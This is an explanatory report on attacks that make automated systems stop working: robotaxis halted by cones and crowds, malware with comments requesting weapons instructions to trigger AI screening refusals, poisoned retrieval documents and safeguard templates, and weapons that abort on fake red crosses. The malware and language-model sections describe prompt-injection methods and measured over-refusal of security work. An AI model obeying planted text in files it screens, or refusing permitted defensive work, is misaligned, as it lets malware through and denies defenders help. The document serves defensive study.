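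Developers could shrink the margins, but Wan and colleagues warn that the existing values may be tuned to prevent collisions. A margin of 0.4 metres is sensible at 50 km/h if the box turns out to be a person about to step out. The researchers suggest varying the margin with speed instead, because a slow car needs less room. If Apollo accepted 0.25 metres at walking pace, the 2.7-metre lane would leave 2.2 metres, and the car could drive through slowly. Choosing the right margin for every speed, vehicle and road is harder, and they left that to later work.

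The other suggestion is to detect the attack itself, for example by spotting a suspicious arrangement of objects on both sides of the road. I am less hopeful about this one, because two boxes that fell off a lorry may look the same as two that somebody placed there.

 Even a car that recognised the pattern would still have to decide whether to drive between the boxes.

### Do learned planners share the flaw?

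All three planners follow rules that programmers wrote. Learned planners instead derive their decisions from examples of driving. Wan and colleagues regarded them as experimental in 2022, but that view is outdated now that Waymo relies on a large learned model.

A learned planner doesn't necessarily have a fixed margin, so the lane-width calculation doesn't apply to it directly. If its training included drivers who squeezed between obstacles, it may do the same. But a separate layer that checks paths, such as Waymo's, could have strict margins and might reject a good path that the learned model proposed.

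Over-caution may also be harder to find in a learned planner. Apollo's developers can look up the 0.4-metre figure and change it, whereas a learned model's caution depends on a vast number of parameters. PlanFuzz's distance measure relies on comparisons written in code, so for learned planners the researchers suggest replacing it with the model's gradient, which shows how small changes to the input affect the output. The planning invariant can stay the same, because a car should drive along an empty lane whatever software it runs.

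Street incidents are weaker evidence than a test of this kind. Westword, a Denver newspaper, reported that a Waymo car got stuck among cones and lane closures in the middle of Colfax Avenue in August 2026, and it didn't mention an attacker. The incident suggests that modern robotaxis still have trouble with cones, but it doesn't show whether the learned model, the checking layer or some other rule kept the car there.

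### Cones, crowds and a Toyota Corolla

People have been stopping robotaxis on purpose since at least 2023. That July, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing that a traffic cone on the bonnet would disable a Waymo or Cruise car (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The group opposed the expansion of both services and posted the video before a vote on the expansion (Fortune, 2024).

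Journalists disagree about why the trick works. Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, writes that the software treats the cone as an active construction hazard that the car cannot pass, which would be a withholding rule. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, mentions such a rule but also describes protesters obstructing the cameras with cones. A car that stops because its cameras are covered has lost part of its view, which is a different problem from obeying a cone it sees clearly. The rule better explains why cars stop for cones on the ground, which leave the cameras uncovered.

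Waymo began offering rides in Denver in September 2026, and by late November its investigators had linked about 30 incidents to one man. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that he stops his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, takes cones from the boot, places them around the vehicle and throws eggs at it. Sometimes he drives off and leaves the cones in place. According to *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, the Denver Post obtained the police report. The Corolla's registered owner supplies cars to Lyft drivers, which led several reporters to suspect a grudge against driverless taxis, but nobody has publicly identified the man or established his motive.

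A parked Corolla would stop a human driver as well, so the first part of the routine exposes no flaw in Waymo's planner. Once the Corolla has gone, a human driver could get out and move the cones, or nudge one aside with the car. An empty robotaxi has nobody to move them, and a rule against crossing a line of cones keeps it in place. Under the strict definition in *Too Afraid to Drive*, this is not a planning flaw, because the cones really are in the way. It is still semantic denial of service in the broader sense, because a cue that anyone can buy stops a working car.

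At least one of the cars had a passenger, Jeff Hunley, who was riding towards the Union Station neighbourhood when the man targeted the car, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, which relays a New York Times report. Hunley said he was more shocked than scared, felt safe inside, and doubted that the man had noticed him.

A crowd can stop a robotaxi without cones by surrounding it. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) reports that police in San Francisco's Marina District responded to a crowd around some Waymos shortly before 2 a.m. in September 2025. Men climbed on top of one car, and at one point three cars had stalled. Motor1 reported that police in Austin had to move a group away from a Waymo after it disrupted traffic. These cars were right to stay still, because the alternative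 was to drive at people. Anyone who knows that a robotaxi will always yield can take advantage of it, and human drivers were already doing so at junctions years ago.

A stationary car is also easier to attack. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco surrounded a Waymo and someone threw a firework inside. Nobody was in the car, but in a similar attack, a rule against harming people outside the car could leave passengers unable to escape.

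### Why Denver prosecutors saw no crime

Waymo authorised its investigators to report seven of the Denver incidents and seek criminal charges. Deputy District Attorney Philip Reinert decided against charges and called the dispute a civil matter, which would leave any lawsuit against the man to Waymo. Matt Jablow, who speaks for the district attorney, explained to the Denver Post that prosecutors saw no crime because the man had damaged nothing.

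Waymo did lose money, because it had to take the cars out of service and clean them. Reports disagree on how much. Tangermann gives roughly $2,000 for all the incidents together, while Cuthbertson gives $800 to $2,000 for each vehicle, which would come to between $24,000 and $60,000 for 30 attacks. The difference could matter in court if the seriousness of a charge depends on the cost of the damage.

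Whether cleaning costs count as damage is debatable. Jason Dunn, a former US attorney for Colorado, thinks they probably meet the threshold for criminal mischief, according to HeadTopics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, an unsigned summary of a Daily Mail article. Prosecutors would have to prove that the man knowingly caused the damage.

The district attorney's office has since softened its position. Jablow told Denverite, a local news site, that the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney's Office to find a legal way to stop the man. Waymo spokesman Dan Mahoney called any vandalism unacceptable and said the company would support officers who thought enforcement was justified. On December 3, Stumpf reported that officials were still investigating.

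San Francisco prosecutors had an easier case in August 2025, when they charged a man with vandalising Waymo vehicles but not with making any of them stop. The San Francisco District Attorney's *MAN CHARGED IN CONNECTION WITH MULTIPLE VANDALISM INCIDENTS OF WAYMO VEHICLES* (2025) lists three counts of vandalism causing more than $400 of damage and one involving a smaller sum. The complaint alleges that the man dived onto a Waymo's bonnet and put a cone on its sensors, according to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*. It also alleges that he damaged tyres, a mirror and a sensor on other cars and caved in a windscreen.

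Both cities' prosecutors therefore looked first at damage, but the main effect of semantic denial of service is lost time, so laws against obstruction fit better. Section 18-9-107 of Colorado's statutes makes it an offence to obstruct a street knowingly and without legal privilege. Obstructing a street means making passage impossible or unreasonably inconvenient or hazardous. The law does not require damage, and it applies whether or not the blocked car has a driver. The Denver reports mention no law written specifically to protect driverless vehicles. A passenger's confinement might support a charge of false imprisonment, but in Colorado the offender must confine someone knowingly, and Hunley doubted that the man had seen him.

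Prosecuting someone for placing the boxes in *Too Afraid to Drive* would be even harder. Leaving two boxes on a verge may be no worse an offence than littering, since they don't block the road. Wan and colleagues point out that the stopped car could be cited instead, because it is what blocks traffic.

### A robot that learned to avoid children

The same problem affected a robot moving at walking pace in a Japanese shopping mall. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) studied a wheeled robot that travelled around the mall and politely asked people in its way to move. Some children refused and kept blocking it, and a few went on to kick or punch it. The robot's sensors detected the children correctly, but because it only asked them to move, they could control where it went by refusing.

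The team built a statistical model to estimate when such abuse was likely, based on how long people had been interacting with the robot, how crowded the area was, and whether those nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres, a rough way of telling adults from children. When the risk was high, the robot moved to a busier area or towards taller people, whose presence tended to restrain the children. In trials in the mall, this reduced the abuse.

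The strategy kept the robot out of situations where its polite behavior was a weakness, so that behavior didn't have to change. The drawback is that a robot isn't doing its job while it is moving away from children, and a child who enjoys chasing it can still send it off course. A robotaxi has less room to escape. It could avoid a street where people had repeatedly trapped vehicles from its fleet, but it can't drive away once a car has stopped in front of it and cones surround it.

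## Can an AI model's safety refusals be used to stop it doing its job?

Developers train AI models to refuse some requests, such as for help making a biological weapon. Like a robotaxi's rule against crossing a line of cones, this training can stop the system from acting, and an outsider can trigger it deliberately. The clearest examples come from computer security, where companies use language models to screen files for malicious code. The attacker writes the file and so chooses part of what the model reads.

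### How a decoy works

Programmers write comments in their code to explain it to human readers. A computer skips them when it runs the program, but a language model that inspects the file usually reads them too. An attacker can put a request about a forbidden topic in a comment at the top of a malicious file. If the model treats the comment as a request from its user, it may refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious code.

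This decoy combines a triggered rule with a prompt injection, like the written signs that redirected robots. The refusal can come from the model's own training or from a guardrail, a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs.

A refusal doesn't let malware through by itself, because the outcome depends on what the screening system does next. Let *r* be the probability that the decoy causes a refusal, *m* the probability that the model misses the malware when it does answer, and *a* the probability that the system ends up approving a file after a refusal. The probability that the malicious file gets through is

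*ra* + (1 − *r*)*m*.

Suppose the model misses 10 per cent of malicious files and the decoy makes it refuse half the time. If the system approves every refused file, the attacker's chance of success rises from 10 to 55 per cent. If the system always catches the malware after a refusal, the chance falls to 5 per cent. If the decoy doesn't change the model's miss rate, *m*, it helps the attacker only when *a*, the chance that malware gets through after a refusal, is greater than *m*.

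### Decoys in real malware

Attackers first tried telling the model that a file was harmless. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces this approach to FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its opening comment told AI models that the script only generated prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman's team at Cisco Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four attackers.

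The team has collected 84 malware samples from four families that contain text aimed at AI analysis. In its tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour about 35 per cent of the time. That figure covers steering of any kind, not only refusals.

In June 2026, attackers used forbidden topics. They published altered versions of scientific software on PyPI, a public library of Python packages. The altered versions carried Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals passwords and access keys and uses them to spread. This wave of attacks became known as Hades, the attackers' name for their stores of stolen data.

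*Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) describes the file that carried the worm. Its first 99 lines were a comment that imitated a classified briefing and contained a request for instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons. The malicious code was on line 101.

Researchers at Socket, a software security company, thought the text was probably an attempt to trigger a refusal, according to SC Media. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes their explanation that a weak system might refuse, become confused or classify a file too early if it feeds the start of the file to a model. Socket added that other methods would still work, such as searching the code for known patterns or watching what it does.

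The decoy didn't hide the packages for long. Raj's company, Endor Labs, says it quarantined the six packages it examined within 30 minutes. The attackers had uploaded them with a JavaScript tool that Python developers don't normally use, which Raj calls an immediate red flag. Stolen data began to appear on the attackers' GitHub account about 20 minutes after publication, but nothing connects those thefts to the decoy. (Other counts of the wave are higher. SecurityWeek cites an estimate of at least 29 packages.)

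ESET, a Slovak security company, publicised a second case in late August and gave a fuller account in September. UAC-0099, a group ESET describes as Russia-aligned, had used a malicious script against a target in Ukraine, and a comment in the script asked for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. The script was meant to install MATCHBOIL, which only this group uses, to deliver further malware. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, the group typically targets the transport and energy sectors.

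ESET infers from the comment that the attackers expected the target's defences to include an AI system. In other recent attacks, the group also checked for well-known analysis tools running on the computer, which makes this inference more plausible.

These cases are attempts to cause refusals, but there is no public evidence that a decoy has worked against a real defender. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reports don't name any model or security product that GuardBreaker defeated. The accounts of Hades don't name any either. A success might go unnoticed, though, because the screening system would have marked the file as safe.

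### Making a system refuse harmless requests

Researchers described the underlying weakness in 2024. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a revised version of that work, studied safeguards that classify each request as safe or unsafe. A user's software often adds a stored template to whatever the user types. If an attacker alters the template, the safeguard may block everything that user sends. Let *f* be the safeguard's verdict, with 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. For every harmless text *u*, the attacker wants

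*f*(*u* + *t*) = 0 and *f*(*u* + *t*′) = 1,

where *t* is the original template and *t*′ is the altered one.

The attack begins with an openly dangerous request that makes the safeguard block harmless text beside it. A program then repeatedly replaces and deletes parts of the request, favouring versions that are shorter and look less dangerous but still cause a block. Adding about 30 innocuous-looking characters made Llama Guard 3, a publicly available safeguard model, block more than 97 per cent of users' requests.

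This attacker needs to know the safeguard's parameters and have access to the victim's template. Someone who can alter files on the victim's computer could do plenty of other damage, although blocked requests may attract less attention. A malware author needs to know only the safeguard's parameters, because they already control the file the model will read.

The experiment also weakens Fetterman's argument that defenders can always detect decoy text because it has to be in plain text. If 30 innocuous-looking characters can cause a refusal, a search for alarming words could miss them.

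In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) attacked retrieval-augmented generation systems, which look up documents before answering. They compare the user's question with stored documents and pass the closest matches to a language model. The attacker cannot alter the model but can plant a document, for example by editing a Wikipedia page.

Each planted text had two parts. The first made the system retrieve the text, and in the simpler version of the attack, this part was a copy of the question the attacker wanted to block. The second contained a forbidden request. The researchers thought the model might ignore this request and answer from the other documents, so they surrounded it with wording that drew the model's attention to it.

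They planted one text for each target question, in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million documents. They tested only questions the system had answered before the attack. The table shows the percentage of these it then failed to answer.

| Question set | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini | Range across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 94.7% | 79.3% | 91.4% | 64.7–97.1% |
| Natural Questions | 68.6% | 25.4% | 51.6% | 25.4–68.7% |
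| MS-MARCO | 44.8% | 24.6% | 48.4% | 24.6–64.6% |

GPT-4 answered about three-quarters of the questions in two of the sets despite the attack. Failure to retrieve the planted texts explains little of this resistance. When the team excluded questions for which no planted text was retrieved, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions rose only from 25.4 to 26.8 per cent.

The HotpotQA results are harder to interpret because the system failed to answer 43 per cent of that set's questions even without an attack, compared with 13 per cent in each of the others. The researchers also counted "I don't know" as a success for the attacker, so some failures may have occurred because a planted text displaced a useful document rather than triggered a safety rule. All eight models are now old.

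### False reassurance and very large files

*Adversarial deception* (2026), from the internet company Cloudflare, reports a much larger test on malicious code. In March 2026, Cloudflare found a script on its network with thousands of lines of comments addressed to AI models, in several languages, claiming that the code was safe. Its researchers added similar comments to 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive, then asked seven models to judge the scripts, making 18,400 calls in all. Because the comments falsely claimed the code was safe, most of the results are about deception rather than refusals.

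One of the cheaper models flagged 90 per cent of the scripts without added comments, but only 67 per cent of those with up to 20. With 1,000 comments, most models treated the repetition as a sign of fraud, and another of the cheaper models flagged 91 per cent of the scripts.

Refusals appeared only at that extreme. At least two of the most advanced models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. Cloudflare warns that an automated system might then never order the file to be blocked. The company left malformed answers out of some detection rates, so those rates don't show how often a file received no verdict.

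A file's size affected detection more than its comments did. The models flagged nearly all the scripts under 500 kilobytes, but only 12 to 18 per cent of those over 3 megabytes, where harmless library code surrounded the malicious part. Average detection also fell from 67 to 53 per cent when comments made up less than 1 per cent of the file. Cloudflare attributes this drop to the comments' subtlety, but file size may explain some of it. Twenty comments of 100 characters each make up less than 1 per cent of a file only if it has more than 200,000 characters, so this group probably contained more of the large files that the models tended to miss anyway.

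The Hades file was about 5.4 megabytes, so its size may have hindered AI analysis more than its forbidden text did. The comparison is inexact, because the rest of that file was encoded malware rather than harmless library code.

### Why Claude ignored weapons text but refused malware-like code

Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, tested forbidden text more directly, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The study was mainly about whether misleading names in obfuscated code, which is scrambled to make it hard to read, survive when the model unscrambles it. Guzmán Lorenzo also tried several ways to make the model refuse to analyse a harmless program that draws a moving network diagram.

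One group of seven tests added text that played no part in the program, including wrong comments, legal threats and requests about weapons. In every test, the model identified the text as dead code or prompt injection and continued its analysis. The tests were exploratory, each was run only once, and only some included weapons text.

Another test added functions that behaved like malware, for example by assembling credentials or ransom notes. When the code was readable, Opus and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each refused in all three runs.

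Opus could set the weapons text aside and still explain the program, but the malware-like functions were part of the code it had to explain, and they had no innocent interpretation. A function named after credential theft that only calculated a distance did not cause a refusal, because the model recognised it as physics code despite the name. In these tests, the model's response depended more on what the code did than on how alarming its wording was.

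The sample is very small, and the scoring makes the refusals hard to interpret. The study automatically counted responses as refusals if they contained words or phrases such as "malware", "compromised" and "do not run". A manual check of ten responses agreed with the automatic scores, but a response that warned the user about malware could still count as a refusal, even though such a warning is the correct verdict for a system that screens files.

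Obfuscating the malware-like functions reversed the result in a single run, where Opus unscrambled and analysed them in full. The operator's prompt also affected refusals. On a program with misleading names but no malware, there were refusals in all five runs when the prompt presented the task as security work, compared with none in five under the ordinary prompt.

The Hades and GuardBreaker decoys were comments, the kind of text that Opus ignored. An attacker who added malware-like functions instead would give the defender more evidence that the file was malicious. Adding them makes sense only if the attacker expects the screening system to approve files that the model refuses to analyse.

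Rao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Acoda*, had more success by changing the code itself. Their software searches for effective combinations of eight changes, such as giving variables alarming names and adding insecure code that never runs. The combinations succeeded up to 70 per cent of the time on seven models, including GPT-4o. That figure counts misunderstandings as well as refusals, because the researchers wanted to protect companies' code from AI analysis. In a preliminary test with dangerous-looking code, two small models each refused in fewer than half of their 30 responses.

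### A string that always caused a refusal

Anthropic once documented a test string that made Claude 4 models end a response with a refusal every time. *Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String* (zabuqasem, 2026) summarises Nick Frichette's analysis of how an outsider could use the string to disable an application. The outsider only had to place it in something the application passed to the model, such as a document, a log or a shared chat.

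If the application resent the earlier conversation with each new message, the string went with it, and every later request failed until someone removed the string or reset the session. The string no longer works. When it did, a filter could easily have removed it because it never changed, but no filter could cover every possible request about weapons.

### Over-cautious models and careless pipelines

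Critics of current safeguards argue that models refuse too much security work even when no attacker is involved. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 real examples from a US college competition in which students defend computer networks. Models refused requests that contained security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 34.3 per cent of requests for malware analysis and 43.8 per cent of those for help strengthening a system's defences.

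The critics blame rules based on a request's topic or wording instead of its substance. In *Same Request, Different Outcome*, by the AI security company Irregular, three leading models refused one prompt and complied with another that asked for the same actions, because the stated intent was different. Irregular proposes that a model should use the technical content of a request to weigh the harm its answer could do against the benefit to defenders.

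ESET puts more of the responsibility on the system around the model, arguing that no language model should have sole authority to declare code safe and that a missing answer should trigger further checks. BugsToday likewise advises defenders never to treat a refusal as a finding that code is safe.

ESET's point is decisive for whether malware gets through, because a decoy doesn't help an attacker if the system handles refusals well. But a refusal is a useful alarm only if the model rarely refuses harmless files. Suppose a company screens 10,000 files a day, ten of them contain decoys, and the model refuses all ten. If it also refuses 1 per cent of the harmless files, about one refused file in 11 is malicious. If it refuses 34 per cent of them, the figure is about one in 340, and analysts may start to ignore the alarms. The 34 per cent is only an illustration, because the competition's requests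 weren't a sample of files awaiting screening.

### How well the remedies work

Fetterman recommends building screening systems to always treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. Cloudflare's simplest way to do this is to remove comments before the model reads the code, which would have removed the decoys in Hades and GuardBreaker. The system should keep a copy of the comments, because a request about nuclear weapons in a scientific software package is good evidence that something is wrong.

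Removing comments doesn't help when the decoy is in a variable's name or in code that never runs, as in *Acoda*. Cloudflare also suggests replacing names with neutral ones, such as "variable1", which removes decoys in names but not those in code that never runs.

Warning the model about hostile text is less reliable. Guzmán Lorenzo tested four prompts on obfuscated code with misleading names, including one that warned Opus that the names might be adversarial. The wrong names survived in all 12 runs. When the prompt instead asked for a new program that did the same thing, one wrong name survived in only one of five runs, and another disappeared completely. These tests concerned misleading names, so they don't show how well a warning would prevent refusals.

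Retrieval systems need other defences, because they can't discard the documents they are supposed to read. Suo and colleagues tried paraphrasing, filtering out unnatural or duplicate text, and retrieving more documents, and report that some of these were insufficient.

Treating a refusal as an alarm stops the decoy from letting malware through, but attackers could then fill the analysts' queue by submitting thousands of harmless files with decoys. ESET warns of a similar tactic, in which attackers steer an AI system towards steps that need human review and exploit the delay. A company can reduce this risk by holding each refused file for automatic checks and sending analysts only the files those checks can't settle.

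The second check should work differently from the first, because another language model may have similar safety rules. Opus and Haiku, for example, both refused the same malware-like code. A program that searches code for known patterns, or runs the file in isolation and records what it does, has no rules about forbidden topics for an attacker to trigger. Juraj Janosik, ESET's vice-president for artificial intelligence, told Help Net Security that some of these methods may also be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models.

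Another proposal is to give verified defenders models with fewer restrictions. Verification would have to happen outside the conversation, for example when a company opens its account, because *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that models refused more often when users said they had permission. A model with looser rules only on hacking might still refuse to process a file that mentioned nuclear or biological weapons, as both 2026 decoys did.

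But a screening model doesn't need permission to discuss weapons. It can decline the request in the comment and still report what the rest of the file does, much as Opus set aside the text that Guzmán Lorenzo added.

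## Could an enemy exploit a weapon that is built to spare protected people and places?

The law of war protects hospitals, medics and soldiers who surrender. A weapon that recognised them and held its fire could save lives, but an enemy might then protect an ammunition truck by painting a red cross on it. Outsiders could trigger the rule that stops the weapon from firing, much as they can stop a robotaxi with a line of cones.

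### A weapon that can only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposed such a weapon and called it "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI. A person chooses the target and orders the strike as usual. On the way to the target, the weapon's software looks for protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites such as hospitals, and signs of surrender. If it perceives an unexpected one in the area the strike would affect, it does not carry out the order, follows a failsafe procedure and logs the event for review.

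If *H* means that a human has ordered the strike and *P* that the software perceives an unexpected protected object or behaviour, the weapon strikes only when

*H* and not *P*.

The MinAI software can cancel a strike but never start one. If someone hides a real red cross from it, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the software. If someone shows it a false red cross, it wrongly cancels the strike. The design can still cause harm, because a missile that aborts in flight has to land somewhere, and officers who trust the software may check their targets less carefully.

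Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI with the ethical governor, a prototype by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. In their account, a robot's tactical software proposes a lethal action, and the governor uses formal logic to test the proposal against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when it may fire. The governor has to determine whether an attack is permissible, including whether it is proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians would not be excessive compared with the military gain.

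They call this approach "maximally just". It could ensure that a robot carries out an ethically required attack, which MinAI cannot do. But it has to interpret far more, which they argue creates more chances of a fatal error. MinAI needs only a short list of prohibitions, which programmers could write into the weapon with existing technology.

The case for such a safeguard is strong. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, cite an analysis of more than 1,000 incidents in which military forces harmed civilians, the vast majority through human error. They also describe how US forces in Afghanistan and a Saudi-led coalition in Yemen attacked hospitals that had reported their locations and displayed a red crescent. A machine that detected an emblem the crew missed might have prevented some of these attacks, but it would have needed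 a suitable sensor, because the infrared that many pilots use may not show a coloured marking.

### How much easier is a machine to deceive than a pilot?

An enemy might defeat a purely preventive weapon by displaying whatever it spares. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) expect adversaries to exploit a constraint on intelligent weapons in general, which must act within international law or risk implicating their makers and government in war crimes.

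Human pilots who obey the law already have this weakness. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel a strike if it becomes apparent that the target has special protection. An enemy could therefore get a law-abiding pilot to cancel a strike by painting a red cross on a military target.

MinAI may call off a strike on less evidence than a pilot would need. A pilot who sees a red cross on a truck that is firing rockets can conclude that the cross is false. MinAI might abort anyway, because its designers deliberately gave it little ability to interpret a scene. The enemy therefore gains from MinAI only when it calls off a strike that a person would have carried out. A trick that works on one weapon will also probably work on every other weapon with the same software.

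Such a weapon might be harder to fool if its software interpreted a little more of what it detects. Devitt and colleagues used a standard detector to find tents and red crosses in video, and inferred that a cross was on a tent when its box lay inside the tent's box. Software could use the same method to detect a cross on a rocket launcher. The method would be less useful for armoured vehicles in general, because some of them are ambulances.

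### What the law forbids

Galliott and Scholz reply that the deception is illegal. They call the use of a red cross to avert a lawful attack an act of perfidy under Article 37 of Additional Protocol I. (The United States has signed the Protocol but not ratified it.)

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes it unlawful "to kill, injure or capture an adversary by resort to perfidy". Perfidy means leading an adversary to believe that the law entitles them to protection, or obliges them to give it, while intending to betray that belief. Examples include feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status. The same article permits ruses such as camouflage and decoys, so using an inflatable tank as a decoy is lawful.

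On its wording, Article 37 does not forbid a soldier from painting a red cross on an ammunition truck and driving it to safety, because doing so does not kill, injure or capture anyone. Article 38 does forbid it, because it bans improper use of the red cross and red crescent whatever the result. It also bans deliberate misuse of other recognised protective signs, including the flag of truce. Galliott and Scholz are right that the false emblem is unlawful, but they rely on the wrong article.

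The mistake matters more for surrender, which also stops a MinAI weapon. Suppose soldiers raise their hands until a drone aborts its strike, then run away. They have used no emblem or flag and harmed nobody, so neither article clearly forbids what they did. Even if they shoot the drone down afterwards, they have not killed, injured or captured anyone.

It is also uncertain whether deceiving a machine can count as perfidy. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, considers two readings of Article 37. One treats the weapon as an extension of its owner's will, so deceiving the weapon counts as deceiving the owner. Kwik prefers the other, which takes "adversary" to mean a human being, because a machine merely executes its programming. The argument for perfidy is stronger if a false label leads a human operator to cancel a strike, but MinAI aborts without involving an operator.

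Galliott and Scholz mention that an enemy might use an adversarial pattern to paint a red cross that a weapon would recognise but people could not see. Article 38 forbids improper use of the emblem, but a pattern that no person would recognise as a red cross may not count as the emblem. Kwik leaves open whether making software label soldiers as Red Cross personnel is misuse, but suggests that intent would be easier to establish if the soldiers had sought that particular label. Soldiers who only wanted the software to overlook them might get that label by accident.

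An enemy can also use the presence or movements of real civilians to shield military objectives from attack, although Article 51(7) forbids this. Under Article 51(8), a violation does not release the attacker from its duties towards those civilians, so the attacker must still call off a strike that would harm too many of them. MinAI's list covers emblems, sites and surrender, so an ordinary crowd would not necessarily stop a weapon that relied on that list, but would stop one whose software also counted civilians.

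Kwik asks whether tricking such a weapon into detecting dozens of civilians on an empty roof would count as human shielding. Kwik's first instinct is that it would not, because the trick puts no civilian in danger, but there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

The table applies the three articles to these cases.

| Trick | Article 37: perfidy | Article 38: emblems | Article 51(7): human shields |
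|---|---|---|---|
| Paint a red cross on an ammunition truck and escape | No breach | Breach | No breach |
| Use the same truck to approach and kill enemy soldiers | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| Raise hands until a drone aborts, then run away | No clear breach | No clear breach | No breach |
| Use a pattern that only software reads as a red cross to reach and kill soldiers | Disputed | Unclear | No breach |
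| Move civilians onto the roof of an arms depot | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| Make software report civilians who are not there | No clear breach | No breach | Disputed |

The law is a weak safeguard against this tactic in any case, as Galliott and Scholz partly acknowledge when they write that many actors do not comply with it. The truck would still have escaped even if a court later convicted the soldier who painted it.

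### Checking emblems with the Red Cross

Galliott and Scholz also argue that a false emblem could expose the people who display it. An army could ask the Red Cross about a suspicious site, and a conspicuous new cross might attract aerial surveillance. Such detection works best against fixed sites. If a red cross appears on a warehouse overnight and no medical organisation knows about it, the army has reason to suspect that the emblem is false.

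The check is not conclusive, because armies' own medical units and many civilian hospitals may also display the emblem, so a site that the Red Cross does not recognise may still be a genuine hospital. Humanitarian organisations might also hesitate to take part. Devitt and colleagues note that these organisations have historically avoided sharing communication technology with militaries, to preserve their neutrality.

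The shortage of time is a harder problem. Most of the attacks on hospitals in Yemen occurred during dynamic targeting, where forces select targets at short notice. Devitt and colleagues warn that even checking an existing list of prohibited targets may not suit such operations. If forces don't have time to check a list, they are unlikely to have time to send an inquiry to the Red Cross.

Digital emblems could speed up the check. Devitt and colleagues recommend Whiteflag, a protocol for sending protective signs and distress signals over a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. A receiver can verify who sent a message, and the sender can encrypt it so that hostile forces don't learn where a hospital is. The protocol had reached level 5 on a nine-level technical readiness scale, so it worked but still needed operational testing. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes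 an emblem that machines could detect at several frequencies, and considers encryption and authentication as protection against misuse.

Authentication identifies the sender but does not prove that the truck carrying the beacon contains medicine. A weapon also could not safely ignore every emblem without a digital signature, because some field hospitals would have only a painted sheet. An enemy could therefore still paint an emblem to avoid attack.

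### When is an emblem "unexpected"?

Galliott and Scholz offer another answer to deception, which is that MinAI responds only to the unexpected presence of a protected object or behaviour. In *AI in Weapons*, a conference version of the paper, the targeting process determines what is expected, not the weapon. If planners know about a red cross on a bunker and have established that it is false, they can therefore order the strike, and the weapon will not abort because of that cross.

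Neither version covers an emblem that appears after planners have chosen the target. On the natural reading, the weapon aborts because the emblem is not in the target data and is therefore unexpected.

| When the emblem appears | Does it count as expected? | What the weapon does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order, and planners judge it false | Yes | Strikes |
| Before the order, but planners overlook it | No | Aborts |
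| After the order, while the weapon is on its way | No | Aborts |
| Before a second order, after planners have reviewed the first abort and judged the emblem false | Yes | Strikes |

The condition therefore defeats an old fake emblem that planners have investigated, but not one that soldiers unroll when they hear a drone. The weapon cannot distinguish that sheet from the emblem on a real hospital that the planners missed, and MinAI is meant to protect such hospitals. Designers could program the weapon to ignore emblems that appear late, but it would then ignore most surrenders, since soldiers usually surrender after an attack has begun.

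This trick delays the attack, which helps the enemy more when the target can move than when it is fixed, like a bunker. If an army needs 20 minutes to review the abort and send another weapon, a truck travelling at 60 km/h could be 20 kilometres away by then. The army may also lose a missile if the failsafe procedure is to crash it somewhere empty.

The condition also creates a risk that the weapon will strike a real hospital, because it treats the hospital's emblem as expected if planners have wrongly decided that the emblem is false. MinAI corrects oversights, but not planners' mistaken judgements about emblems they can see.

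### Would open data help?

Galliott and Scholz want developers around the world to share MinAI's code and data, including pictures and video of red crosses in realistic settings. They expect open testing to make the software harder to trick, and free access to help poorer countries and put moral pressure on arms companies that don't use it.

Better recognition would help against adversarial patterns, especially those that make software miss a genuine emblem. It would not help against an enemy who puts an ordinary red cross on an ammunition truck, because the weapon would recognize the cross and abort more reliably.

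Openness also helps attackers. Feldman and colleagues warn that anyone can download a public model and study it for inputs that make it respond wrongly. Those weaknesses may survive when a developer adapts the model for military use, because adaptation changes only a small part of the network. The researchers recommend building several different models for the same task, so that an adversary who obtains one cannot rely on it to attack the others. Armies could still benefit from sharing test images if each trained its own software.

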